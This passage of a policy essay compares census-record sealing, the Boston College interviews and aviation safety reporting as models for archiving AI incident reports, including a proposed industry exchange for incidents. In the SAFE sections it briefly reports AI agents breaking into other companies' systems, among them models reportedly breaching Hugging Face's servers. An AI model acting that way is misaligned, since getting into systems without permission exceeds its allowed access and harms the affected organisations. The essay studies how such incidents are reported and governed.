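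He also argued that release would be unfair to no one, because nobody in 1939 had expected secrecy. Unlike a census form, the householder's form had carried no statement of confidentiality, and officials had later used the register to help reunite evacuated families and to prepare the 1944 electoral register. He added that nineteenth-century censuses had opened after about 80 years on average. The panel replied that the form had not warned of publication either, that people had been obliged to answer, and that only candidates and their agents had received the wartime electoral register. It concluded that people in 1939, like people in 2009, would expect the state to keep such details private "whilst the individual was alive".

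Etchells also said that all the information was available elsewhere. A similar point had helped to open the Bottesford entry, but the panel did not accept it for living people. It said that no public source would show where they were at the time of the registration, who was with them or what work they did. The panel unanimously dismissed the appeal in March 2010.

The panel also quoted something close to an official reason for the 100-year rule. The Registrar General for Scotland had said that ideally he would wait "until the death of the last person" in a census before opening it. Since that was impractical, he thought 100 years would ensure that few were still alive. This fits the obvious guess about the rule's purpose, though it doesn't prove that anyone reasoned that way in 1966. With the register, the archive now tries to wait for each person's death before opening their record, which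 the Registrar General thought impractical for a whole census.

### What it costs to check each entry

The register went online on 2 November 2015, according to *General Register Office*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for the series. An entry stays closed until 100 years after the person's birth, or until someone proves that the person has died. The 100-year figure comes from a proposal to assume a lifetime of that length, which the Lord Chancellor's advisory council on records accepted in February 2004.

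Most of the checking needs no human judgement. NHS staff marked many deaths on the 1939 Register before 1991. Findmypast, which runs the main online version, compares the remaining names and birth dates with the official death indexes and opens an entry when it finds an exact match. It also regularly opens the entries of people who have reached 100. Family Tree's *Almost 400,000 individuals available to search on the 1939 Register* describes one batch of newly opened entries. At one count, Findmypast had matched more than four million closed entries to deaths, and 33.9 million entries were open to search.

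That count left the records of roughly six million people closed, including the difficult cases. Deaths abroad were probably not reported to the register, and The National Archives says that this includes most deaths in the Second World War. The record of a soldier who was a civilian in September 1939 and died in Italy in 1944 could therefore have stayed closed for decades on the assumption that he might still be alive.

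A relative can ask for such an entry to be opened. Findmypast subscribers who find the closed entry themselves get the check free. For others, The National Archives' *Request a search of closed records within the 1939 Registers* sets a non-refundable fee of £24.35 and accepts only an official death certificate as proof. An answer can take 20 working days. The entry then takes another 10 to 20 working days to appear on Findmypast, and 12 to 18 months to appear on Ancestry, a rival site. At £24.35 each, individual searches for six million people would cost almost £150 million. Nobody needs to pay that, because computers do most of the matching and the remaining entries open with age, but the figure gives an idea of what one-by-one release would cost for records that a computer can't match to anything.

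Entries are also sometimes opened by mistake while the person is still alive. Anyone who notices can ask for the entry to be closed again, and Findmypast has a button for this, but by then other people may have read or copied it. The fixed date for census returns avoids this problem, but it keeps every return closed long enough to cover the longest-lived people.

The public version of the register also omits a column of codes, used for registration and NHS purposes, from the right-hand page of each two-page entry. The National Archives itself has no access to this column. Leaving sensitive material out of the copy is a simpler way to protect it than closing it, but the archive then has nothing to open later.

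Opening entries one by one gains less time over a plain 100-year closure as the years pass. By the end of 2026, the only entries still closed belong to people who were twelve or younger in 1939. The last of them will reach 100 in September 2039, so the register will be fully open about when a plain closure would have ended. But tens of millions of entries for the dead came out up to 24 years sooner. Their early release depended on death, which officials record for almost everyone and which ends most of the objection to release. AI records have no obvious equivalent of a death certificate. A company can retire a model, but its successor may have the same weakness.

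### Asking the householder: Australia and Canada

Australia used to destroy its named census returns once it had extracted the statistics. Since 2001 the form has included an optional question on whether the National Archives of Australia may keep each person's return and open it after 99 years. If the person agrees, the return goes into what the government calls the Census Time Capsule; otherwise, including when the answer is left blank, the statistics office destroys the named information.

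Australia's seal on the returns that survive is stricter than Britain's, where a court can order disclosure. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census of Population and Housing* (2016) states that nobody, including courts and tribunals, may see them for any purpose during the 99 years. The bureau says its rules for the 2026 census keep the same arrangement, with returns closed until 2125.

Just under ten million people, or 52.7% of those counted, agreed in 2001. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Almost 10 million people agree to be in the Centenary of Federation* (2002) gives rates for some groups, and they differ a good deal.

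| Group in the 2001 census | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Earning $1,500 or more a week | 65.2% |
| Born in England or Scotland | 60.4% |
| Born in Australia | 55.4% |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 49.8% |
| Aged over 89 | 47.2% |
| Aged under five | 45.8% |
| Born in China | 45.3% |
| Born in Greece | 45.0% |
| Born in Viet Nam | 42.4% |

The rate rose steadily with income. Someone born in England was about 1.4 times as likely to be in the capsule as someone born in Viet Nam, so Australia will look richer and more British to historians in 2100 than it was. The rate was also low for small children, who were too young to answer for themselves, so other people decided whether their records would survive.

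In 2006 the share who agreed rose to 56.1%, or 11,256,886 people, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census Time Capsule delivered to the National Archives vaults today* (2007). People who filled in the form online agreed more often (67.4%) than those who used paper (57.5%). Both figures are higher than the national one, presumably because the national total includes people for whom nobody returned a form.

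Agreement rose again between 2016 and 2021. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Report on the quality of 2021 Census data* (2022), by an independent panel, interprets this as a sign that the public felt better about privacy. For the 2016 census, the bureau had announced that it would keep names and addresses for longer, and some members of the public and of Parliament had said they would withhold their names. Attacks on the website had also led the bureau to take the online form down for almost two days. The report may be right, but it also found that more people answered the archiving question in 2021. Since a blank counts as a refusal, some of the increase may have come from people who had skipped the question before.

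The bureau insists on consent for much the same reason that Britain has its statutory bar. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Census of Population and Housing*, a planning paper for the 2011 census, argues that keeping only the returns of people who explicitly agree will maintain public confidence and cooperation, but it does not measure the effect. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Consultative Processes Pay Dividends* explains that the foundation was wary of the 2001 scheme but did not oppose it, because people could choose and had enough information about the choice.

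Keeping returns only by consent leaves a permanent gap. The .id article *census time capsule* points out that a 56% consent rate in 2006 meant historians lost the individual details of the other 44%. Compulsory censuses have gaps too. Thousands of women are missing from the 1911 returns because they joined a suffragette boycott. But a boycott takes more effort and nerve than leaving a box empty, which is all an Australian householder has to do to be left out of the archive.

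Historians will at least know how large the Australian gap is. Everyone still had to complete the census, so the published statistics include people who refused to have their returns archived, and researchers can use those statistics to correct for the missing groups. If AI companies could choose which incident reports to deposit, nobody outside would know how many they had withheld. They would probably withhold the most damaging ones, since they have the most reason to keep those secret. Australia's refusals skew the record by income and birthplace, but they don't systematically remove the returns historians would most want to read.

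Canada began asking a similar question in 2006 but later dropped it in favour of opening returns after 92 years. Householders there can no longer keep their returns out of the archive. The record therefore won't have gaps like Australia's, but householders have to trust the closure period.

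## Promises of secrecy overridden: the wartime US census and the Boston College interviews

American householders have also had to trust a closure period, and in 1942 Congress suspended the law that kept their census answers secret. In 2011 the US government sought sealed interviews in which people who had taken part in the Northern Ireland conflict described it to researchers for Boston College. A statute protected the census answers and a contract protected the interviews, so the cases test how well each kind of promise holds when a government badly wants the records.

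### The 72-year rule

The United States opens named census returns after 72 years. The rule began in October 1952 with an exchange of letters between Roy Peel, director of the Census Bureau, and Wayne Grover, the Archivist of the United States. The reason for the figure is obscure, as it is for Britain's hundred years. NPR (2022) reports that archive staff used to explain it as the length of a lifetime, though average life expectancy was closer to 73 years when the rule became law. The 1880 returns opened in 1952, when they were 72 years old, so Peel and Grover may have turned that one case into a rule.

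The 72-year rule rested on letters that officials exchanged in 1952, which were a weak legal basis. Before the 1900 returns were due to open in 1972, a later director argued that the agreement was invalid because it conflicted with the census confidentiality law. Congress settled the matter with *Public Law 95-416* (1978), which requires releases to follow the 1952 letters and any later amendments to them. The Act doesn't mention 72 years. According to the US National Archives (2022), the archive and the Census Bureau can change the terms by agreement if they publish the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The American date is firmer than the English one because nobody has to keep renewing it, but the two agencies could still change it without asking Congress.

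A separate law, Title 13 of the US Code, keeps the returns secret in the meantime. Under section 9, the bureau may use people's answers only for statistics and show individual returns only to sworn staff. Anyone who wrongfully discloses them faces up to five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). Section 9 also keeps census reports out of evidence in any legal proceeding unless the person or company concerned consents.

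### A promise before there was a law

President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census assured householders that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". But the secrecy clause in the census statute of the time covered only businesses, not householders. During the First World War, officials used individual answers from 1910 to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). They argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law.

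Margo Anderson, a historian, and William Seltzer, a statistician, have done most of the archival work on this subject. They found that in the 1920s the Census Bureau regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages to help enforce a tax on firms that employed child labour. They also repeat a story about Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who had refused to give Congress figures on individual car makers. When a committee chairman threatened to subpoena the records, Stewart supposedly answered, "You do, and I'll burn them first."

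In 1929 Congress put the promise to individuals into law, adding that the government could "in no case" use their information to their detriment. At first the bureau repeatedly refused requests from the FBI, and in late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment to give themselves access. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* describes how William Austin, the census director, led the opposition. The government dropped the amendment early in 1940, partly because it feared that fewer people would answer that year's census.

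Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, was working on a bill to open individual answers to the intelligence agencies. It passed the Senate and stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, Capt asked for an executive order to get around the law, but that failed too. The budget director then refused to include the repeal in the administration's draft of a war powers bill. Capt arranged for an amendment to go straight to a House committee, which quickly approved it. The New York Times reported at the time that the committee meant to "take back the promise" made to householders in 1940. The amendment became law in March 1942 as part of the Second War Powers Act.

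The statute had therefore blocked the intelligence agencies for more than two years, and repealing it took an Act of Congress that newspapers reported. But the Census Bureau, which held the records, led the campaign for repeal. Replacing one director had been enough to turn the bureau from the law's chief defender into the chief advocate of repealing it. Chris Pounder raised a similar concern about the British statistics board when he asked what would happen when its members changed.

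### Neighbourhood counts and a list of names

The bureau made two kinds of disclosure during the war, and only one of them needed the repeal.

The first kind consisted of tables that gave the army block-by-block counts of people of Japanese ancestry in California, Arizona, Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Idaho and Arkansas. The army used census tables like these to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens. The confidentiality law did not forbid block counts because they name nobody. Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for tables that cover areas small enough for someone to find and target a group. An AI archive could make the same mistake if it kept every incident report closed but published monthly counts by type of product, because in some months a count could refer to only one company.

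The second kind consisted of names. On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. Seltzer took this speed as a sign of "a well-established path". The list, which included a Census Bureau employee, had 76 people on it, the youngest aged one, according to the New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*.

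The stated reason for the request was President Roosevelt's safety. Seventeen months earlier, a man on a train to an internment camp had reportedly said that Japanese Americans should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. The man had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. Anderson and Seltzer could not establish whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. They found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, reported that the bureau had also disclosed information to the FBI and war planning agencies. All of this was legal under the 1942 Act.

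The 76 names on the list were a tiny share of the 131 million people counted in the census, and the block counts probably did far more harm. But the Census Bureau denied for decades that it had handed over any names, and its apology in 2000 covered only the neighbourhood data. The bureau had no record of the 1943 request. Anderson and Seltzer found the memos 64 years later in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. Charles Louis Kincannon, a former census director, objected in his *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009) that the pair treated disorganised official records as a sign of conspiracy. He may be right about motive, but either way the people who supplied the information would not have known about the disclosure. A sealed archive would need a log of every early disclosure, held by somebody other than the custodian.

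### Repair, and new pressure in 2026

The wartime power ended in 1947. The next breach came in 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled that the confidentiality law did not protect copies of census forms that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept in its own files. The government wanted the copies for an antitrust case. Congress reversed the result in 1962, and a 1976 Act removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers, as Anderson (2022) explains in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*.

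Nobody seems to have measured whether the wartime disclosures made later householders less honest, and since the bureau denied the worst of them, few people could have reacted. An earlier episode gives better evidence. A short-lived tax law of 1924 allowed newspapers to print the names and tax payments of high earners, who had not expected it. When the 1940 census asked about wages for the first time, around 5% of active wage earners, or 1.2 million people, withheld the figure. Cullen and Nicholas (2026), in *Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government*, found more withholding in counties where people had read the printed lists, but only among those old enough to remember them, which suggests that the disclosure of tax records still made people less willing to answer the census some fifteen years later.

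The same study found little sign that people feared the government itself. Japanese residents at higher predicted risk of internment were less likely to withhold their income, which Cullen and Nicholas attribute to pressure to comply. But these residents answered two years before internment, so the result can't show how people behave after a government has used their answers against them. If companies resemble wage earners at all, they may worry more about rivals and customers reading a record than about officials reading it, and a long closure addresses the first worry.

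Census confidentiality came under new pressure in 2026, though Congress has not changed section 9. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that in June the Trump administration banned the bureau from using statistical noise. These small random changes to published figures stop readers from working out one person's answers. The bureau must still by law keep people anonymous, so it may have to publish less about small areas. If it cuts too little, it runs the old risk of publishing tables that identify particular people.

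In September the administration proposed leaving many immigrants out of the count that decides each state's seats in Congress. Roll Call (2026) reports that the census might include a citizenship question for this purpose. CREW (2026), a watchdog group that opposes the plan, says the bureau might also obtain people's legal status through agreements with other agencies. The group asked the Department of Homeland Security for copies of its agreements with the bureau, and the department replied that it could not identify any. Such agreements could bring data into the bureau without disclosing census answers, but the bureau would then hold information about each person that immigration officers would very much like to have, and only an ordinary statute would prevent it from sharing that information with them. A new president could still reverse the plan in 2029, before the count takes place.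 Anderson is alarmed by the plan, and in *The 2030 Census is in Trouble* (2026) she also mentions political appointments at the bureau and instructions to staff not to communicate with the public. Given what Capt did, who is appointed may matter as much as the statute.

### The Boston College interviews

Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and others active in the conflict. The college kept the interviews in a secure section of its library. A lawyer for the researchers later told an appeal court that promises of confidentiality were "what made possible" the project, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. This is plausible, since some interviewees were describing serious crimes.

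Boston College's contract with Ed Moloney, the journalist who directed the project, said that interviewees would receive guarantees "to the extent American law allows". The form that interviewees signed left those words out. It restricted access until after their death and added that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". Moloney's contract at least implied that a court might order disclosure, but the form did not warn the interviewees, who were the people at risk.

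British authorities investigating the killing of Jean McConville, who had disappeared from her Belfast home in the early 1970s, asked the United States for help under a treaty on criminal matters. In May 2011 a commissioner appointed by a US court served subpoenas on Boston College for the interviews of two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price. A second set in August demanded every interview with information about McConville's abduction or death. Courthouse News reported that the college handed over the Hughes material because he had already died. The college fought the other demands.

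Boston College lost in December 2011, when Judge William Young ordered the release of Price's interviews. In January 2012 he ordered the release of 85 interviews under the August subpoena. Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had worked with him on the project, then brought their own appeal, which the First Circuit, a federal appeal court, rejected in 2012. It held that breaking a promise of confidentiality "is not by itself a legally cognizable First Amendment or common law injury". The court relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to let reporters withhold their sources from a grand jury. The First Circuit thought the case for disclosure was stronger here because the government also had to honour a treaty.

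The college did better in its own appeal the next year. The First Circuit's decision, *In re* (Torruella, 2013), rejected the government's claim that judges had no power to block a subpoena issued under the treaty. The court then read the interviews and cut the number to be released from 85 to 11, as Courthouse News reported. It withheld the others because they contained nothing relevant to McConville, not because of the promise of secrecy. Letters Blogatory's *Belfast Project* calls this part of the decision "pretty unsatisfying" because the interviews stayed under seal and outsiders can't check the result.

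Price died in January 2013, while the appeal was pending, and the college argued that the case should end with her. The court disagreed because the investigation covered everyone involved in McConville's death. Releasing an interview once the interviewee dies can therefore harm the living, since a dead IRA member's account can incriminate several of them. The 1939 Register mostly avoids this problem because each entry concerns one person. An AI incident report is closer to the interview, because its release can still harm a company's former engineers, customers and partners after the company has closed.

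In 2014 police in Northern Ireland arrested Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, and prosecutors charged him in connection with McConville's murder, relying on recordings that they said were of him. Police also arrested Gerry Adams, then president of the political party Sinn Féin, questioned him for four days and released him without charge. In 2019 a judge in Belfast refused to admit the recordings as evidence and told the jury to acquit Bell. The judge considered them unreliable, partly because people who expected secrecy until death could lie as freely as they could tell the truth.

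That ruling complicates the hope that people will give honest accounts if the records are sealed. Secrecy can encourage people to disclose facts they would otherwise withhold, but it also prevents anyone who might contradict them from seeing what they said. An engineer writing for readers fifty years from now could blame a colleague who will never see the accusation. In 2014, Boston College also offered to return recordings to interviewees who wanted them back, so historians may lose much of the collection that the promise of secrecy was meant to create.

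### How strong the law has to be

Census secrecy was protected by statute, so the intelligence agencies needed a new statute to override it, and they failed several times before getting one. Boston College had only a contract, which an ordinary subpoena overrode in about seven months without any legislator taking part. Most US states have shield laws that let reporters resist subpoenas, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that these generally don't cover academics and would not have applied in federal court. Without a statute behind it, a confidentiality agreement between an AI company and an archive would leave the company in roughly the position of Boston College's interviewees.

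Defenders of sealing can fairly reply that such breaches are rare. Britain's statistics board has a good record of resisting police requests, and few wartime disclosures of American names are known. They can add that a legislature can protect records from subpoenas, as Congress did when it kept census reports out of evidence. A clause like section 9 would probably have let Boston College keep its interviews secret.

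I expect the reply to hold in ordinary years, but the count of known breaches depends on the surviving records, and the 1943 breaches stayed hidden for most of a lifetime.

A secrecy law may not hold in an emergency, because a later legislature can always repeal it. Congress repealed the wartime census's secrecy protections when the records had become most useful to the government. A serious AI accident would tempt legislators to do the same with sealed AI records.

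A privilege for AI records would also be harder to justify than one for census forms. After the St. Regis case, Congress could protect companies' copies of their census forms without withholding much important evidence, because a census form is rarely the best evidence of wrongdoing. An AI incident report may be the best evidence. If the privilege covered only the archive's copy, people suing over an incident could demand the company's own copy and the logs behind it, and the seal would protect very little. If it covered those too, it would take evidence away from the people the system had injured.

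## Aviation safety reports and the AI exchange modelled on them

To encourage pilots to report their own mistakes, the United States has NASA permanently remove the reporter's identity from each report. NASA makes the lessons public while they are still useful, instead of closing the records for decades. This is the main alternative to a time lock, and in August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed something similar for AI incidents.

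### How NASA's system works

In 1966 Bobbie Allen, a US air safety official, complained that the industry learned nothing from near misses, even though each one left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, quotes him and traces the American reporting system to December 1974, when an airliner hit the ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports, because it expected people to report more if their regulator never saw their names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a flight training website.

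In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one of his own safety reports. He was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The controller had told him to remain clear of restricted airspace, but he thought he had been cleared to enter it and briefly clipped the corner. Nothing happened, but he had broken a rule, and another pilot could easily make the same mistake in worse conditions.

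The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to such a report. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers or anyone else can fill in a form, which includes a strip for their name and contact details. NASA staff screen each report first. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. Both kinds are sent with the names still on them. With any other report, staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions before they stamp it with the time and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy. They warn the FAA about an urgent hazard only after they have returned the strip and deleted anything else that might identify the reporter or the people named in the report.

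The stamped strip can protect pilots from a penalty. The FAA may not use the report itself in an enforcement case, but it can still learn of the event from someone else and find that a pilot broke a rule. Even then, it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent, with no crime, accident or lack of competence involved, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Each person has to file separately. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, writes that some pilots had tried to file for their first officers as well, but that a report protects only the person named on the strip.

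A federal regulation stops the FAA from using the reports, but the promise to waive penalties appears in FAA guidance, which by its own terms doesn't have the force of law. Pilots seem to trust the promise anyway. Boldmethod puts the number of reports NASA has received at more than 1.5 million, which works out at roughly 30,000 a year. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

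That record comes from one of the agencies that set up the system, and the wartime census disclosures showed how long a breach can stay hidden. But NASA is in a stronger position than the Census Bureau was, because it has already mailed most of the names back to the pilots. A court or a new director can't get those names from NASA's files.

The public never gets the complete record, only a searchable database and a bulletin called CALLBACK. A historian can read that a pilot misheard a clearance but can never check the account with the people involved. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how often pilots make a particular mistake.

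### Does protection bring in more reports?

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where reporting first fell and then rose sharply. Danish pilots had been filing safety reports with no protection from journalists or prosecutors. In 1997 freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what some reports contained. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. According to Christensen, an official at the authority, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

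Danish air traffic controllers also kept quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, and parliament unanimously changed the law the next year.

In Denmark, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports now have to report safety problems and can be fined if they don't. In return, people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who leaks one commits an offence, as does a British official who leaks a census return. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that investigators at the air traffic service may give managers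 a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Managers can then retrain the person or remove them from duty, but not as a punishment.

In the first year controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. Most of the new reports concerned kinds of event that controllers had not been reporting at all. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold rather than 65-fold. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for an international aviation conference. The increase lasted, with the authority receiving 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year by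 March 2007.

These figures can't show how much of the increase came from secrecy, because Denmark made reporting compulsory, widened the list of reportable events and granted immunity all at once. The air traffic service also briefed every controller and set up a new investigation department. The figures count reports and don't measure how frank they were.

The fall after 1997 is better evidence about secrecy, since Christensen mentions no change in punishment at the time, but that evidence is only two annual totals from one small country. A Dutch case suggests that fear of prosecution is a separate cause. In 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon writes that Eurocontrol,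 the European air traffic agency, linked the prosecution to a 50% drop, apparently in incident reports.

New Zealand's experience also suggests that hiding names may matter less than limiting punishment. People there could ask the aviation authority to remove their identity from a report, but GAIN Working Group E found that they rarely did. The authority believed that many people hesitated to report because the law made ordinary carelessness an offence.

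Household surveys seem less sensitive than safety reports. Even if the publication of tax records caused every refusal that Cullen and Nicholas counted in the 1940 US census, the census lost only about 5% of its answers about wages, whereas the number of reports in Denmark halved. One likely reason is that householders had a legal duty to answer, while a pilot who says nothing about a near miss will often get away with it. AI companies are more like the pilots in this respect.

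### The proposed AI exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect reports about AI agents that break into systems or nearly do. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting for the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The alliance had more than 120 members by then, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

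Members would have to report any case where an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a rule that a company's belief that its agent was in a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it". Companies often test agents in simulated networks, so without this rule they could cite that belief as a reason not to report.

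After an incident, the member would preserve the agent's prompts, step-by-step activity logs, permissions and credentials, the tools it used, and records of any human approval. It would tell the affected organisation as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for warning customers whose data may have leaked. The member would then have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary factual account, and 90 days to give an update on repairs.

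SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), they could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use. If this worked, a company with the same weakness might learn of it within months, which would not be possible under a long seal.

The foundation presents NASA's system as a model, but the two differ in ways that matter.

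| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Organisations |
| Who receives the report | A public agency that cannot punish | An industry exchange, with governments as observers |
| Events that caused harm | Accidents go to investigators with names attached | Members report them to the exchange |
| Reporter's identity | NASA returns it and keeps no copy | Removing it is a design principle, with no working procedure yet |
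| Original evidence | NASA keeps an account without identifying details | Members preserve detailed logs |
| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations | None |

SAFE's backers blur the distinction between accidents and less harmful events. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as a way to analyse "flight accidents", and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder. Investigators use flight recorders after accidents, but NASA's system passes accident reports to other agencies without any promise of secrecy. An AI agent breaking into another company's servers is more serious than a plane briefly entering restricted airspace. SAFE would therefore ask companies to report frankly on the kind of event that aviation does not protect people for reporting.

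The alliance doesn't appear to have adopted or revised the draft since August. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI published its own reporting framework in mid-September and disclosed six more incidents.

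### Objections to SAFE

The lack of legal protection may be the most serious problem. *flight recorders without immunity*, an article by the software vendor TinyFish, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If a company keeps every prompt and log for SAFE, people who sue it can seek those records too. The Boston College interviews showed that a subpoena can override a promise of secrecy, and the draft makes only a limited promise.

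Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security firms routinely exchange information about attacks, but they are usually describing what an outsider did to them or their customers. In a SAFE report, a company could be admitting that its own agent was the attacker. It's hard to infer much from the members' enthusiasm while the largest AI developers remain outside the alliance.

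Legislators could offer AI companies something like the pilots' waiver, but Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thinks they would struggle to persuade voters to accept it after the summer's break-ins. He has a point. The FAA waives penalties for individuals who made an honest mistake and caused no accident. A waiver for a company whose agent had damaged someone else's business would be far more generous, and it would come at the victim's expense if it also blocked lawsuits. A waiver limited to near misses would be easier to defend and closer to what aviation does.

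SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. The draft rules out control of the exchange by any single vendor, but Accascina objects in CircleID that no international public institution appears in it. He wants public bodies to help decide what counts as an incident and how the lessons reach countries with few members, though he doesn't want the United Nations to run SAFE or read its confidential reports. He compares SAFE with ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet names and addresses, which he says took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy. Companies could change SAFE's categories fairly easily now, but they will be reluctant to once thousands of reports have been sorted under them.

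TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) argues that the draft's list of the evidence an incident should leave behind also determines which events nobody will recognise as incidents. A company that logs little would have less to report and might look safer than a careful rival.

Companies would also have considerable control over what the public learns. They would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A company that expected a lawsuit could almost always find a legal constraint to cite. Accascina accepts that a company should be able to correct errors and point out real dangers, but he doesn't think it should be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He would keep reports confidential and lessons public by default, and make any exception narrow, documented, open to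 review and limited in time. The time limit would bring SAFE closer to the census, because a company that delayed publication would have to set a release date.

A voluntary exchange has few ways to enforce such rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, which is informal and shaped by mutual agreement, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority, usually required by law. SAFE sets deadlines like those in incident reporting but relies on its members' goodwill, so a member that finds a deadline too burdensome can presumably leave.

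Aviation regulators can also learn of incidents that pilots don't report. Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray into the wrong airspace. The waiver is attractive partly because a pilot who stays silent might still be caught and punished. But an AI company that detects a near miss in its own logs may be the only one that knows about it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. That benefit is modest, but an archive can only preserve reports that someone has written.

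### Removing names when there are few suspects

When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, the pilot could be any one of hundreds of thousands. Even Denmark, with its small aviation industry, had more than 6,000 licences in 2003. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so removing the name from a report about one of them may do little to conceal which company it was.

If each detail in a published summary ruled out half of the remaining candidates, a reader would need about thirteen details to identify one of 6,000 licence holders, but only two or three to identify one of five companies. The month, the type of test and the kind of organisation affected might be enough to identify the company. The logs would usually identify it sooner, because they contain the names of its models and internal tools.

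SAFE's own rules make secrecy even harder. The affected organisation would learn almost immediately whose agent had broken in, and would have no obligation to keep that secret. A company that published a factual account within 30 days would presumably have to name itself.

A vaguer summary would protect the company better, but another developer would learn almost nothing about what to fix from "an agent obtained a password". The exchange could instead wait until several companies had reported similar failures, then describe them together. Readers would find it harder to trace a failure to a particular company, but other companies might remain exposed to the same failure while the exchange waited. For a rare and serious incident, there may never be a second case to combine it with.

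Anonymity is more likely to hold for the many businesses that use AI agents without developing them. The alliance's members include BlackRock, Capital One and Visa. A report that a bank's agent had opened the wrong customer files could come from any of hundreds of banks. These businesses may also see failures that developers miss, so an exchange that worked only for them would still be useful.

It could also protect individual employees, even at a frontier developer. SAFE takes reports from organisations, but the FAA also takes them from individual aviation workers. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for these workers, including separate ones for pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Reports made through a similar channel for AI engineers could leave out who made a mistake and who reported it. Colleagues on a team of six would probably guess who was involved,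 but the public and most future employers would not.

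## AI incident reports under US and EU law: confidential, with no opening date

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report their most serious incidents to a government office. The state laws exempt those reports from public records requests and set no date for releasing them. They also do little to make companies keep the logs behind a report. A rule like the one for British census returns would therefore disclose more than current law does, but only if companies first had to keep the records.

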